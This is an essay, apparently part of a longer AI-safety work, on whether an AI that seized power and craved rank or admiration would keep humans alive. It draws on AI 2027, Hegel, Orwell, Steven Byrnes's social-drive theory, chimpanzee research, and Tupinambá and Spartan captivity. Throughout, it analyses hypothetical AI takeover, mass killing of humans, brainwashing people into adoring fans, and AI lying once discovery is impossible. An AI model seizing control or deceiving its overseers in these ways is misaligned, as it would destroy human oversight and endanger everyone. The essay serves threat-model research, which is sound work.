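If maintaining an artificial mind takes a hundredth of the resources that maintaining a human does, each human has to count for at least a hundred times as much for the AI to prefer keeping humans. The fraction may well be smaller. By Greenblatt's rough figures, running people as software might take only a thousandth of the resources needed to keep Earth habitable for them, even before the AI simplifies their minds.

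The condition doesn't depend on the AI's total wealth. However rich it becomes, an AI that always wants more rank would waste resources by keeping humans who don't meet the condition, because it could gain more rank by spending those resources on minds it makes. So the hope that humans might survive because they take up such a tiny part of an AI's resources doesn't apply to this kind of AI.

Humans have the advantage of already existing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an artificial mind takes 1,000 units of resources to build and 1 unit a year to run, that a human takes 100 units a year to keep alive, and that the AI gains equally from outranking either. After ten years the artificial mind has used 1,010 units and the human 1,000. After eleven years the totals are 1,011 and 1,100. An AI that plans ten years ahead or less would therefore keep the human. An AI that plans eleven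 or more years ahead would start building replacements immediately and keep people alive only until the replacements were ready.

### Why a human might count for more

An AI that wants to outrank others might value outranking one human as much as outranking a hundred minds it made. One reason is that humans built the AI, gave it orders and lost the planet to it, and no mind it makes afterwards can have done any of that.

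Substitutes for humans also have problems. An exact copy of the AI would want to be on top too, so it would be a rival. The AI could design something docile, but outranking a mind it built to be docile may count for little, like beating a chess opponent you have drugged. Humans avoid both problems because they are too weak to threaten the AI and it didn't design them to lose. I think this is the best argument that a desire to outrank others would protect people in particular.

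But neither of these reasons requires many people. Victors have usually been content with a few trophies, and the first captive probably matters more than the millionth. Suppose the AI values the first human as much as 1,000,000 made minds, the second half as much, the third a third as much, and so on. If a human takes 100 times the upkeep of a made mind, the AI keeps adding humans as long as the next one is worth at least 100 made minds to it. It stops at 10,000 people and fills the remaining lower places with made minds.

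If the AI kept ten thousand people, humanity would survive, but more than 99.999 percent of the people now alive would be dead. If artificial minds needed only a thousandth of the resources a human needs, the AI would keep 1,000 people, and at a millionth it would keep one. These numbers are made up, but better technology probably would reduce how many people the AI keeps, since it has much more room to cut the resources needed by artificial minds than those needed by human bodies.

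An AI that wanted to keep people as trophies might not need to keep them alive. In *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that values people as relics of its own history. It might keep their brains in amber or store a file of how their atoms were arranged, and perhaps occasionally run a digital copy of someone. An AI that wanted proof that it had outranked people could be satisfied with the file, although one that wanted them to acknowledge its rank would have to run the copy.

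### The approving creatures in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025, has an ending in which an AI replaces people in just this way. American and Chinese AI systems secretly agree to hand over to a joint successor called Consensus-1, which inherits the distorted goals of both. By early 2030 its robot economy has filled the industrial zones that governments set aside for it and large parts of the ocean. It builds around people for about three months, then finds them too much in the way. In mid-2030 it kills most of them within hours, using biological weapons it has already spread through major cities. Drones kill the few survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies.

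The AI then covers the Earth with data centres, laboratories and particle colliders. It also creates bioengineered creatures that resemble humans about as closely as corgis resemble wolves. They sit in something like an office all day, look at readouts of the AI's work and excitedly approve of everything. This satisfies some of the drives of Agent-4, an earlier American system whose goals Consensus-1 inherited.

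The AI in this scenario wants approval rather than rank. One can want approval from an equal or a boss, and the office setting suggests that the AI still wants to hear it is doing its job well. The creatures need not be inferior or feel inferior, and they seem to be enjoying themselves.

An AI that wants to outrank others needs minds to acknowledge its rank, but it could build those minds itself, so this desire might not give it a reason to keep humans alive. The scenario AI 2027 describes a similar substitution, in which an AI that wants approval gets it from human-like creatures it has built, after every human is dead.

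An AI that wants admiration could have reason to kill eight billion people and engineer new creatures to admire it, even though this seems wasteful. In the scenario, people occupied land the AI wanted for factories, and their admiration was unreliable. Even in 2029, with most diseases cured and poverty gone, some people are scared or unhappy and post angry messages that nobody reads. The engineered creatures take up a few offices and never complain, so the AI probably gets far more approval from them for the same upkeep.

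AI 2027 is fiction and mentions the creatures in only one sentence, so it is not evidence that a real AI would behave this way. An AI that wants to outrank others might also be harder to please than one that likes to see approval. The creatures have never been able to disapprove, which may not matter to an AI that likes approval but could matter a lot to one that wants to have won.

### Would an AI compare itself with people at all?

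People take no pride in outranking ants, because they compare themselves with other people. Someone who wants to be rich, for example, looks at neighbours, colleagues and old classmates. Social scientists call the people someone compares themselves with a *reference group*. An AI's reference group might contain only other AIs, in which case humans wouldn't count as subordinates and *H* would be zero.

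An AI that competes for rank only with other AIs would treat people as an indifferent AI does. People might die from the effects of its industry or of that competition, but the AI would have no reason to humiliate them.

The objection is strong, and it probably gets stronger as AI systems pull further ahead of people. The best reply is that ants never ruled over us, whereas people once gave the AI orders and could have switched it off, and it had to defeat them to get where it is. A servant who becomes rich may care more about outranking the old master than about outranking other rich people. Unlike ants, people can also understand that they have lost, and can say so in languages the AI learned from them. Developers train AI systems on human writing and compare their scores with those of human experts, so humans may be in an AI's reference group from the start.

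I find the reply fairly convincing for the first years after a takeover, but much less convincing for the next million years. The people who once gave the AI orders will die of old age, and their descendants, like ants, will never have been above it. The AI could avoid this by keeping the original people alive with better medicine. There would then be few survivors, with very long lives, and if those lives were bad, one person could suffer for longer than anyone ever has.

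An AI that learned to seek rank while competing with others might also stop caring about rank once it had no competitors left. This would be an example of what Kokotajlo calls *if-else compromises*, in which an AI pursues one goal if some condition holds and another goal otherwise. What happened to people would then depend on the AI's other goals.

If several AIs share power, they might value people as possessions to show off to one another. Some human societies kept captives partly for the honour it brought among their equals. But such possessions are often worth more when they are rare, so an AI that owned the last hundred humans might prefer not to have a hundred thousand.

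### Hegel on recognition from a slave

A famous passage in *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), by the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, gives a reason to think that an AI that wanted acknowledgement from people would be disappointed if it forced them to give it.

Hegel starts from the idea that a self-conscious being can't establish its independence alone. It may feel certain that it is free and not just another thing in the world, but this certainty stays private until another self-conscious being recognises it as free. When two such beings meet, each wants this recognition, so they fight to the death, each trying to prove that it values its freedom above its life.

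If one of them dies, the survivor gets no recognition, because a dead person can't give it. Hegel concludes that both learn from the struggle that life is as essential to them as freedom. One gives in to save its life and becomes the *bondsman*, and the other becomes the *lord*. The bondsman then works on things for the lord to enjoy.

The bondsman recognizes the lord, but Hegel calls this recognition "one-sided and unequal". The lord wanted an independent being to confirm his independence, and by winning he has made the other dependent, so the bondsman's opinion confirms very little. The bondsman fares better than expected. Fear of death has shaken him out of everything he took for granted, and he acquires "a mind of his own" through his work, which lets him see his own ideas take shape in lasting objects.

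An AI that wanted recognition in Hegel's sense would not kill everyone, and it could not get that recognition by enslaving people. It would have a reason to give them enough freedom to refuse it respect without being punished, because their respect would otherwise mean nothing. Such an AI would resemble a ruler who wants prestige rather than dominance, and life under it might be quite good.

Respect for someone who could kill you at any moment is always a little suspect. After a complete takeover, nobody on Earth would be independent of the AI, however politely it behaved. It could only get fully independent recognition by giving up some of its power, which a system that has just taken over the world is unlikely to do. Hegel argues that the lord doesn't get the recognition he wants, but this doesn't mean the lord understands why. A dissatisfied AI might instead do something worse, such as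 enslaving more people or testing its existing slaves more harshly.

Hegel's argument also implies that a made mind has very little value as a source of recognition. A mind built to admire the AI is even more dependent than a bondsman, so *S* would be close to zero and humans could easily count for a hundred times as much. But a rival AI that had fought and lost would be a better source of recognition than any human. The AI could also let new minds grow up in a simulated world, unaware that the AI exists, and ask for their opinion later. These minds would need more upkeep than minds built to praise it, though not obviously more than humans.

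Hegel was describing self-consciousness, and an AI may not need this sort of confirmation. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that spent much of its early training on video games and came to want scores to go up. It would be distracted from its work if someone added a score counter to its office messaging program. A desire for rank could be just as shallow. An AI that counted declarations of submission would be content with forced ones, and probably with declarations from the simplest minds that could make them.

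The hopeful part of Hegel's story is even less likely to apply. The bondsman becomes independent through work, but an AI with good robots wouldn't need human work. According to a post on the Cambridge Blog, Hegel thought slavery belonged to a stage of history before states, after which legal relations between equal persons must replace it. People under an AI they couldn't resist could reach that next stage only if the AI allowed it.

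### O'Brien on suffering as proof of power

In George Orwell's *1984* (1949), O'Brien, a senior member of the Party that rules Oceania, tortures a minor official named Winston Smith and explains why. He says that the Party seeks power entirely for its own sake, and that real power is power over people, not over things. When he asks how one man asserts his power over another, Winston answers that he makes him suffer. O'Brien agrees that "obedience is not enough", because unless the other man is suffering, you can't be sure that he is obeying your will and not his own.

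An order that nobody would want to follow is a much better test of obedience than one people might follow anyway. If a man sits down of his own accord half the time, he is only twice as likely to sit when ordered if he always obeys as he is if he ignores orders. But if he would put his hand in a fire of his own accord one time in a million, he is a million times as likely to do it when ordered if he always obeys.

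But the test works because the man is unlikely to do the action by himself, so the action doesn't have to hurt. You could order him to recite a particular 20-digit number. The chance that he would pick it by himself is one in a hundred billion billion, and reciting it does him no harm. An AI that could read people's thoughts wouldn't need a test at all. So an AI that only wanted to be sure of its power would have no reason to torture anyone.

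O'Brien's argument is stronger as a claim about what power is. If power means overriding what someone else wants, the subject has to keep wanting something different. The man reciting digits probably doesn't mind doing it, so the ruler hasn't overridden anything. An AI with this motive would need people whose wishes it could keep frustrating, and giving them a comfortable life would defeat the purpose. Unlike the other rank motives discussed so far, this one makes suffering part of the goal.

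O'Brien also runs into Hegel's problem. The Party doesn't kill a heretic while he resists. It first converts him, until he sincerely loves the ruler he hated, and then shoots him. By then he has no will left to override, because O'Brien has emptied him and filled him with the Party, as he promises to do to Winston. The Party therefore needs a constant supply of new heretics to defeat, and O'Brien assures Winston that there will always be one.

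Under an AI like this, humanity could survive for a very long time while each victim lived only until the AI had broken them. The AI might also leave most people alone. In Orwell's novel, O'Brien dismisses the proletarians, who are most of Oceania's population, as helpless like animals and "outside — irrelevant". He enjoys talking to Winston because Winston's mind resembles his own. This illustrates the reference-group objection, and the people O'Brien considers irrelevant are much better off than Winston. But the Party's members are human and live in the same country as the proletarians, whereas an AI that found most people irrelevant could turn their farmland into data centres.

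An AI that wants to outrank others could create minds to dominate instead of relying on humans. In Orwell's *1984*, O'Brien boasts that the Party creates human nature and that people are infinitely malleable. That is doubtful for a human government, but an AI that could design minds could make as many as it liked that would resist bravely and then break. It could also restore a scanned human brain to an earlier state and defeat the same person again. If artificial minds can suffer, replacing humans with them would spare humans without reducing the suffering. If each artificial mind needed a hundredth of the resources a human does, the same resources could support a hundred times as many victims.

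## A brain-like AI given human social drives

An AI might want to outrank people because its builders copied human motives into it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has spent years trying to work out how human social drives work, hoping that some of them would make an AI kinder. But he says the drive that gives people pride and something like a conscience also makes them crave admiration.

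Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, divides the brain into two parts. The *Learning Subsystem*, which includes the cortex, learns about the world from experience. The *Steering Subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits that determine what feels good or bad. These circuits act as the brain's version of a *reward function*, the formula in reinforcement learning that scores an AI's actions so that it learns to do more of what scores well.

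Byrnes imagines that someone works out how the cortex produces intelligence and builds an AI that learns the same way. Present language models work quite differently. The builders of a brain-like AI would have to write its reward function, and could reward it for anything they knew how to detect, including a rising bank balance. Byrnes thinks this scenario would probably end in human extinction, because an AI that ruthlessly pursues almost any goal has reasons to take control.

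Borrowing from human drives is one of his less bad ideas. If people are capable of steering the world towards a good future, an AI with sufficiently similar drives should be too, and if people aren't, no reward function will help. But even an AI with a faithful copy of human drives might not behave like a person, because it would have no human body or childhood, would think much faster, and might have power over everyone it met.

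### Why "status" is too abstract to be innate

Byrnes thinks status is too abstract a concept for people to want it innately, although many people who write about human nature treat it as an innate desire. Genes can build a circuit that reacts to small skittering shapes, which gives people a rough spider detector, but they can't build one that reacts to hearing from Jun that Xiu thinks you're cute, because the genome contains no information about Jun or Xiu. The cortex learns such things after birth and stores them without labels, as something like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". An innate circuit has no obvious way to tell which pattern means respect. Byrnes calls this the *symbol grounding problem*.

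He still thinks that people innately crave admiration in some form. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), he points out that children want respect from a very young age and that some psychopaths seem not to want it at all. He would also be much happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for him. These are everyday observations, not experiments, but they suggest that people want admiration for more than its practical benefits.

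In his explanation, the brainstem has crude detectors for signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or eye contact. When they respond, you stop attending to your own bodily feelings for a fraction of a second, so the feeling the cortex represents at that moment is its estimate of what the other person feels. The Steering Subsystem can use this estimate because it already has signals for pleasure and fear. If the other person seems pleased, you get a reward if you see them as a friend, but their pleasure feels bad if you see them as an enemy.

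The circuit fires especially strongly when someone looks you in the eye or deliberately gets your attention, and at such moments they are thinking about you. So a circuit that makes you want Ahmed to feel good also makes you want Ahmed to feel good about you. Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, splits its rewards into four kinds:

| | The other person isn't thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
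| --- | --- | --- |
| You see them as a friend | *Sympathy Reward*: you want them to be happy | *Approval Reward*: you want them to like and admire you |
| You see them as an enemy | *Schadenfreude Reward*: you want them to suffer | *Provocation Reward*: you want to pick a fight |

In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes traces many motives to Approval Reward. Approval Reward makes people seek credit, avoid blame, and pursue prestige, which means wanting others to look up to them. It also makes them follow the norms of people they admire, so 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. It produces pride as well, because imagining a friend's approval gives a faint version of the reward. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans can enjoy wearing them when nobody is around. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if some people got these small rewards 10,000 times a day.

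Some writers think that prestige is the goal and the rest is a means to it. On their theory, you enjoy bringing Zoe good news because she will think more highly of you afterwards. Byrnes thinks you enjoy it because Zoe is pleased with you now, and any gain in prestige is incidental. He calls this a minor dispute because both theories predict much the same behaviour in people. It could matter more for a very powerful AI, because an agent that plans for its future prestige has a reason to control Zoe's opinions.

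Byrnes suggests a separate *drive to feel feared* to explain why some people like others to fear them. This drive rewards signs of fear or submission in others, such as a rat rolling onto its back. It makes evolutionary sense because a dominant animal gets first choice of food and mates without having to fight. On this account, the human wish for rank comes from at least two drives, one that responds to signs of admiration and one that responds to signs of fear. Neither has rank itself as its goal. An AI with copies of these drives would therefore care about what went on in other minds.

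Nobody has found the neurons that would confirm this theory, and Byrnes is less confident about the particular drives than about the general picture of the brain. But AI developers could write a reward function along these lines even if human brains work differently, so the theory could still describe a possible AI.

### Adoring fans

In 2026, Byrnes wrote an argument between a pessimist and an optimist about what Approval Reward would do in a superintelligent AI. The pessimist says that an AI that wanted people to admire it would brainwash them into adoring it, then rebuild their brains so that they could feel far more adoration than any human can now.

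These fans would be alive, perhaps in large numbers and for a very long time, and might be happy. But they couldn't think badly of the AI, so they couldn't object to anything it did to them. By Greenblatt's definition of death, this would probably count as extinction. The fans also wouldn't have to be human, as the approving creatures in AI 2027 illustrate.

The pessimist also doubts that the AI would stay honest. Byrnes considers himself unusually scrupulous about telling the truth, but he says that when he feels tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. He pictures this because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligent AI could plan so well that discovery was inconceivable, and then nothing would keep it from lying. If so, Approval Reward makes people cooperate only when they have comparable power and can shame one another.

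The optimist replies that people also care about approval they could never get by force or brainwashing, as when someone wants to act in a way that Jesus or a favourite cartoon character would approve of. Byrnes notices that he would hate to be caught lying, even by someone who wouldn't mind the lie. But he hardly minds disagreeing with people in public when he is sure he's right, though he knows they will think less of him. His motive seems to be pride in being honest and correct, and he can fail at that even in private.

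The pessimist argues that pride needs regular contact with reality, and that people become erratic when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore with plenty of power for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. This is weak evidence, because Lee's power was far from absolute and an AI's might be close to absolute.

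Human social drives can restrain an AI even when it no longer risks being caught, at least for a while. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, which makes you anxious even though you know the spider can't get out. Likewise, Alice may feel bad about betraying Bob even when she is certain he will never find out. But an AI that ruled for a million years would have plenty of time to lose such feelings.

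Byrnes concludes that pride in one's own conduct can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AI acquires it in the right way. An AI could take its values from people it admires, as a person might take up wine because his friends think it's great. But it might learn only to *seem* honest, which is easier than being honest and earns the same approval. Byrnes expects such an AI to lie and cheat to get that approval.

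Of his ideas, Byrnes prefers the plan that starts from something the AI already enjoys, though he still expects it to fail. If Bob loves wine from the first sip, he'll come to admire people who know about wine, and then take pride in being one of them. An AI that hated confusion and loved understanding things might similarly come to take pride in being honest and clear.

An AI like this might not need real admirers, because it could imagine them. It would then have no reason to brainwash people, but also no reason to keep them around as an audience. Their survival would depend on what the AI was proud of. Pride in kindness would probably protect them, but pride in honesty alone would not, because the AI could be truthful about a plan to block out the Sun and still carry it out.

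More sympathy would not necessarily make an AI safer, because one that only wanted people to feel good could strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin, or replace them with something that turns energy into pleasure more efficiently. Byrnes relies on Approval Reward to prevent this, because most people take some pride in respecting what others want. The optimist argues that sympathy must have some strength at which it matters without overriding everything else, but neither side knows what that strength is.

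The pessimist also worries that the AI would obey every social norm while slowly shifting those norms towards universal bliss. The optimist answers that an AI with foresight would notice what it was doing and disapprove. This answer works only if the AI's pride extends to the long-term effects of its actions.

### What a guaranteed admirer is worth

The pessimist's AI might get little satisfaction from its admirers. A reader asked Byrnes why people don't form groups and admire one another all day, and he answered that admiration stops being rewarding when it is guaranteed. If Zoe will think you're great whatever you say or do, little is at stake when you talk to her, so you take her for granted and look for someone harder to impress. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* gives the example of Byrnes's nine-year-old son, who craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared about a four-year-old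 who idolised him.

The mechanism is *arousal*, the body's state of alertness, which rises when an encounter seems important. In Byrnes's circuit, arousal scales the reward up or down. As a simplification, let *s* be how much seems to be at stake with an admirer and *a* how strongly the admirer approves. Then

reward = *s* × *a*.

Suppose that *s* = 1 and *a* = 1 for an independent person, and that a person brainwashed into a fan admires the AI 100 times as much. If brainwashing cuts the stakes to a thousandth, the fan's admiration is worth 0.1 to the AI, a tenth as much as the independent person's. If it cuts them to a tenth, the fan's admiration is worth 10. The AI therefore gains whenever brainwashing raises admiration by a larger factor than it lowers the stakes.

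These numbers are invented, and the comparison might favour the fans more than it first seems. After a complete takeover, nobody can help or harm the AI, so the stakes are low even with people whose minds it has left alone. The only advantage those people have over the fans is that their opinion is still uncertain.

Arousal also affects the other drives. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes explains that people feel less sympathy for someone who seems unimportant to them, and he thinks arousal scales the drive to feel feared as well. So when people become helpless, the AI may enjoy their admiration and fear less, and also mind their suffering less. Hegel's lord gets no satisfaction from the bondsman's recognition, and Byrnes's theory suggests that the lord might eventually forget about the bondsman. An AI that began by wanting admirers could likewise drift towards indifference after it had won. It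 would then need some other reason to keep people, as would an AI that only wanted resources.

An AI that still wanted excitement could leave some people free and try to win them over. This would be good for those people, but the AI wouldn't need many of them. It could also compete for the admiration of other AIs, who might be more impressive judges. If it had a drive to feel feared, it might get bored with people it had already terrorised and look for someone still defiant. The Party in *1984* also needs new heretics, but because of its theory of power rather than boredom.

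There are reasons to doubt that the AI would get bored of its human fans. Powerful people often surround themselves with flatterers, which suggests that admiration from dependants keeps some of its value. Eye contact raises arousal automatically, whoever is looking. Parents also care intensely about babies, who are completely helpless, though Byrnes attributes love to separate circuits. Finally, the builders could leave arousal out of the AI, or the AI could remove it from itself. It would then never get bored of its fans, and would have a lasting reason to keep them as they were.

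### Own group, rival group or neither

The AI's social drives might not respond to people. In an exchange of comments, Byrnes considered AIs that grow up in a simulation alongside other AIs of similar power and develop social instincts towards one another. When such an AI later met humans, it might treat them as members of its own group, as members of a rival group, or as things to which social instincts don't apply. Byrnes said he had no idea which it would do, and he thought it was impossible to know in advance.

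The other participant thought that an AI raised among realistic simulated humans would surely recognise real ones as thinking beings. That is plausible, but recognising them isn't enough to protect them. People recognise that pigs have feelings and still keep them in factory farms, while treating some other animals as family.

If the AI saw people as its own group, it would find their happiness and good opinion rewarding. If it saw them as rivals, it would find their suffering rewarding, and a sufficiently hostile AI would attack. If it saw them as neither, it would care about them as much as most people care about bacteria. Byrnes suggests giving an AI detectors for human faces and voices, so that its social drives respond to people specifically. He also worries about the opposite mistake, an AI that spends resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

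An AI could also stop seeing people as members of its own group. As *Social drives 1* explains, sympathy makes it unpleasant to see a friend suffer. This is a reason to help, but also to look away, or to start seeing the sufferer as unimportant, an enemy or less than a person. An AI that had hurt many people during a takeover might find it more comfortable to see the survivors as enemies.

Chimpanzees compete for rank within their own communities but treat outsiders very differently. In *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014) combined 426 years of observation from 18 chimpanzee communities. They counted 152 killings, 53 of which were only suspected. In 62 of the other 99 cases, the attackers killed a member of another community.

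That majority is striking because chimpanzees rarely meet outsiders. At one site, Kanyawara, they did so on only 1.9 percent of the days when researchers followed them. If this figure held everywhere, and the other 37 killings all took place within communities, a killing would be nearly 90 times as likely on a day when two communities met as on other days. This is a rough calculation from one site's figure, but the difference is probably too large to depend on the details.

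Wilson and colleagues examined whether human interference, such as feeding chimpanzees or clearing their habitat, was causing the killings. They found no clear sign that it was. Killings were more common in communities with more males and denser populations. When chimpanzees attacked another community, they typically outnumbered their victims by about eight to one. The researchers concluded that chimpanzees kill to eliminate rivals when the risk is low.

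If an AI had similar instincts and saw people as a rival group, people would be in great danger, since its advantage after a takeover would be far greater than eight to one. Chimpanzees do sometimes spare outsiders they could kill. Attackers sometimes took an infant from its mother and killed it, but left the mother alive even though they seemed able to kill her too. Still, the drive to outrank others probably protects subordinates mostly inside the group, because higher-ranking members can dominate them every day but see outsiders mainly as competitors.

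It is easy to infer too much about humans from chimpanzees. Wilson and colleagues also examined 92 years of records from four bonobo communities and found only one suspected killing. *Tribal violence comes naturally to chimpanzees* (Weiler, 2014) quotes the primatologist Frans de Waal, who notes that bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are. He adds that people are mostly peaceful and marry and trade with their neighbours. A researcher in *Natural born killers* (2014), a University of Michigan release, points out that killing isn't inevitable even among chimpanzees, since its rate varies considerably between populations.

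An AI would differ from all of these apes because nobody has to give it drives that evolved around food and mates. Still, the chimpanzees show that a drive for rank can coexist with killing outsiders.

### Leaving out cruelty and the lust for power

Builders could give an AI human social drives without copying the worst ones. On Byrnes's theory, one circuit produces both compassion and spite, depending on whether it is set to "friend" or "enemy". Builders could permanently set it to "friend" so that the AI never took pleasure in anyone's suffering. Sympathy for the victims and ordinary planning would still be enough for the AI to stop a bully. The drive to feel feared would have its own circuit, which the builders could leave out.

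An AI probably doesn't need spite or a wish to dominate in order to invent a better solar cell. Social drives seem to vary greatly in strength among autistic people, sociopaths and everyone else, yet all of these groups include very capable people.

Leaving out spite could have side effects. In Byrnes's account, people work out what someone else feels by briefly representing the feeling in their own minds, so an AI that had never felt spite might misread spiteful people. He thinks it might need spite at a very low level, or only during training. An error in the friend-or-enemy setting would also be dangerous. If a bug reversed it, the AI would want people to suffer, which is one reason an AI close to human values could be worse than one with no interest in people.

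The craving for admiration would be much harder to remove. Byrnes would rather not give an AI the human desire for status, but in his theory, prestige-seeking comes from the same Approval Reward as pride and respect for norms. Compassion comes from the same circuit as Approval Reward, and the balance between wanting admiration and caring about others' welfare depends partly on experience. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but barely notices people in the distance will tend to care more about admiration. Builders might be able to shift this balance by choosing what the AI reacts to, but they couldn't remove Approval Reward without losing the pride that is supposed to restrain the AI.

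So builders might leave out the wish to be feared and still create an AI that wants adoring fans. That AI could also seek power as a means, like the pi calculator, if it cared enough about the future. Builders may not try very hard to prevent these outcomes. Byrnes says that most of the groups he sees working towards brain-like AI dismiss the risk of extinction or think it is easy to solve. He expects competition to favour ruthless, selfish AIs over generous ones, and he worries that someone will leave out sympathy just to see what happens.

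## Captives held for honour and for labour: the Tupinambá and Sparta

History offers some evidence about how a conqueror with human social drives treats the people it has beaten. Most conquerors wanted several things at once. A Roman senator with a hundred slaves got both their work and the respect that came with owning them, and it is hard to say which mattered more. These motives are easier to separate in two other societies. The Tupinambá of coastal Brazil seem to have kept war captives for honour, while the Spartans kept the people they conquered to farm the land.

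Many victors neither killed nor enslaved their prisoners. In *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), the sociologist Orlando Patterson cites a study of 120 cases of ancient Greek warfare. The victors massacred their prisoners in 24 cases and enslaved them in 28. In the other 68, they seem to have detained them for a while and then let them go. The figures count engagements, not people, but they are surprising given the strong demand for slaves. Large numbers of prisoners were a burden to an army in the field, and most released prisoners still had a home to return to, which nobody would have after an AI takeover.

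### Captives who lived under a death sentence

The Tupinambá were often at war with their neighbours when Europeans reached Brazil in the sixteenth century. According to Patterson, they had no economic motive for taking captives. A living captive was a sign of his captor's courage. The community eventually killed and ate him, sometimes as long as fifteen years after his capture.

Before captives entered the village, the Tupinambá stripped them, dressed them as Tupinambá and decorated them with feathers. They took the captives to the graves of people who had recently died and gave them the weapons and other belongings of the dead to use for a time. Relatives of the dead thought it dangerous to touch these things until a captive had defiled them. The captives then had to dance at the celebration of their captivity.

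After that, their captors usually treated them well. Captives served the men who had taken them, and nobody needed to watch them, because their own people wouldn't take back a man who escaped. This service is slight evidence against the claim that economic motives were absent. But the Tupinambá eventually killed people who had worked for them for years, which would make little sense if they had wanted workers.

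The killing itself brought honour. The Tupinambá captured Hans Staden, a German gunner in a Portuguese fort, around 1550, and he described his nine months among them in *True History* (1557). He reports that a man took a new name for each enemy he killed, and that the men with the most names were the noblest. A captive was therefore worth something to his captor alive, and probably more when killed. This is a serious problem for the idea that people who want rank will keep their subordinates alive, because that idea assumes a dead subordinate no longer adds to anyone's rank.

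Family ties did not end the death sentence either. Staden writes that captors gave a captive a woman to live with, brought up any child the couple had, and might later kill and eat the child too. Patterson notes that the Tupinambá married some of the women they captured but could still kill these wives years later.

Revenge was also a motive. Staden's captors hated the Portuguese, who had lured some of their people onto ships and handed them over to enemies who ate them. Someone who wants revenge needs a member of the group that wronged him, so no docile substitute would have satisfied the Tupinambá. This supports the suggestion that an AI might value outranking humans in particular because humans once ruled over it, although the Tupinambá killed the captives they considered irreplaceable.

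### How good the evidence from Brazil is

Nearly all of this comes from Europeans, who had reasons to make the Tupinambá look savage. Staden's book is a standard reference in a long debate about cannibalism. The anthropologist William Arens argued in 1979 that no reliable eyewitness had ever described cannibalism as an accepted custom, in Brazil or anywhere else. Most specialists on the Tupinambá disagree, partly because Europeans from rival countries and churches described much the same ceremonies. The comparison with AI depends on the captivity and the killing, so it would hardly change if nobody had eaten the victims.

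Patterson's evidence for how captives felt is thinner. It comes from *Voyage au nord du Brésil* (1615) by Yves d'Évreux, a French missionary who was in northern Brazil in 1613 and 1614. He was there about sixty years after Staden's captivity and more than 2,000 kilometres from the area around Rio de Janeiro, where most of the earlier accounts come from. One captive, the son of an important man, told d'Évreux that being eaten bothered him less than dying without revenge. He also said he wanted to be dead when he saw himself without the paint and feathers that important men wore at home. This is one man's statement, which a missionary chose to record.

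Fifteen years is also the longest delay Patterson mentions. He doesn't give the average, which determined how many captives were alive at any time. A village that took two captives a year and killed each after five years would hold about ten at once, and none five years after its last successful raid. The practice could continue only as long as the Tupinambá had free enemies to capture.

### Farming for Sparta

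Sparta's captives replaced themselves by having children. Spartan citizens were soldiers who didn't farm. Unfree people called *helots* farmed for them in Laconia, the region around Sparta, and in Messenia, across the mountains to the west. Thucydides writes in the *History of the Peloponnesian War* that most helots were descendants of the Messenians whom Sparta had conquered long before.

The earliest evidence comes from the Spartan poet Tyrtaeus, who wrote that his grandfathers' generation had conquered Messenia in a twenty-year war. The historian Hans van Wees writes in *Conquerors and Serfs* that the conquest probably took place in the early seventh century BC. Some Messenians fled. Those who stayed, and their descendants, had to give the Spartans half of every harvest for about three hundred years.

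Giving up half the harvest was a heavy burden, but the helots fed themselves and brought up their own children on the rest. Each helot produced more for the Spartans than he took from them, so apart from the risk of revolt, Sparta had no reason to keep only a few. Herodotus says that 35,000 helots accompanied 5,000 Spartans to the battle of Plataea in 479 BC. Ancient army figures are often unreliable, but the helots undoubtedly far outnumbered their masters.

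Historians disagree about what to call the helots. *Helot*, a page on the ancient history website Livius, defines them as serfs who belonged to the state, while the historian Nino Luraghi considers helotry a form of slavery. In a later essay, *Reflections on helotic slavery and freedom*, Patterson suggests that both may be partly right. The Laconian helots may have begun as slaves and slowly become more like tenants, while the Messenians began as free people and became more like slaves.

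Direct evidence about Sparta is sparse, so Patterson argues largely by analogy with other societies. One is Korea, where slaves made up an estimated 30 percent of the population around 1400. Many Korean slaves farmed on their own account, and some owned land or even slaves. Masters rarely sold slaves away from their families, because they wanted to avoid trouble and keep their workers. Yet a Korean who wanted to become an official had to prove that he had no slave ancestors going back at least eight generations. The masters' need for labour made these slaves' daily lives tolerable but did not reduce their dishonour.

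### Beatings, secret killings and a declaration of war

The most humiliating treatment of the helots appears in late sources. Myron of Priene, a Greek historian of perhaps the third century BC, wrote that they had to wear dogskin caps and take a fixed number of blows every year, whether or not they had done anything wrong, so that they would never forget they were slaves. Plutarch, writing around AD 100, says the Spartans made helots perform undignified songs and dances, and also forced them to get drunk and then brought them into the dining halls to show young men what drunkenness looked like.

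Plutarch also describes the *krypteia*, in which Spartan magistrates sent young men into the countryside with daggers. The young men hid by day and killed helots on the roads at night, and sometimes they killed the strongest workers in the fields. Plutarch cites Aristotle as saying that Sparta's chief magistrates declared war on the helots every year when they took office, so that killing helots would not offend the gods.

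It is unclear how much of this is true. Myron wrote after the Messenians had won their freedom, when they had good reason to remember Sparta as cruel, and his history survives only in other writers' quotations. He also said the Spartans often freed slaves, some of whom served in the fleet. Plato, writing more than four centuries before Plutarch, described the krypteia as endurance training and didn't mention murder. Plutarch himself thought the worst cruelty began only after a great helot revolt in the 460s BC.

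Thucydides, a much earlier source, writes that the Spartans invited the helots to choose those among them who had served best in war, and promised to free those chosen. The Spartans expected the first to claim their freedom to be the most high-spirited, and so the most likely to rebel. About two thousand men put on crowns and went round the temples to celebrate. Soon afterwards, by his account, the Spartans did away with them, and nobody ever learned how each man died.

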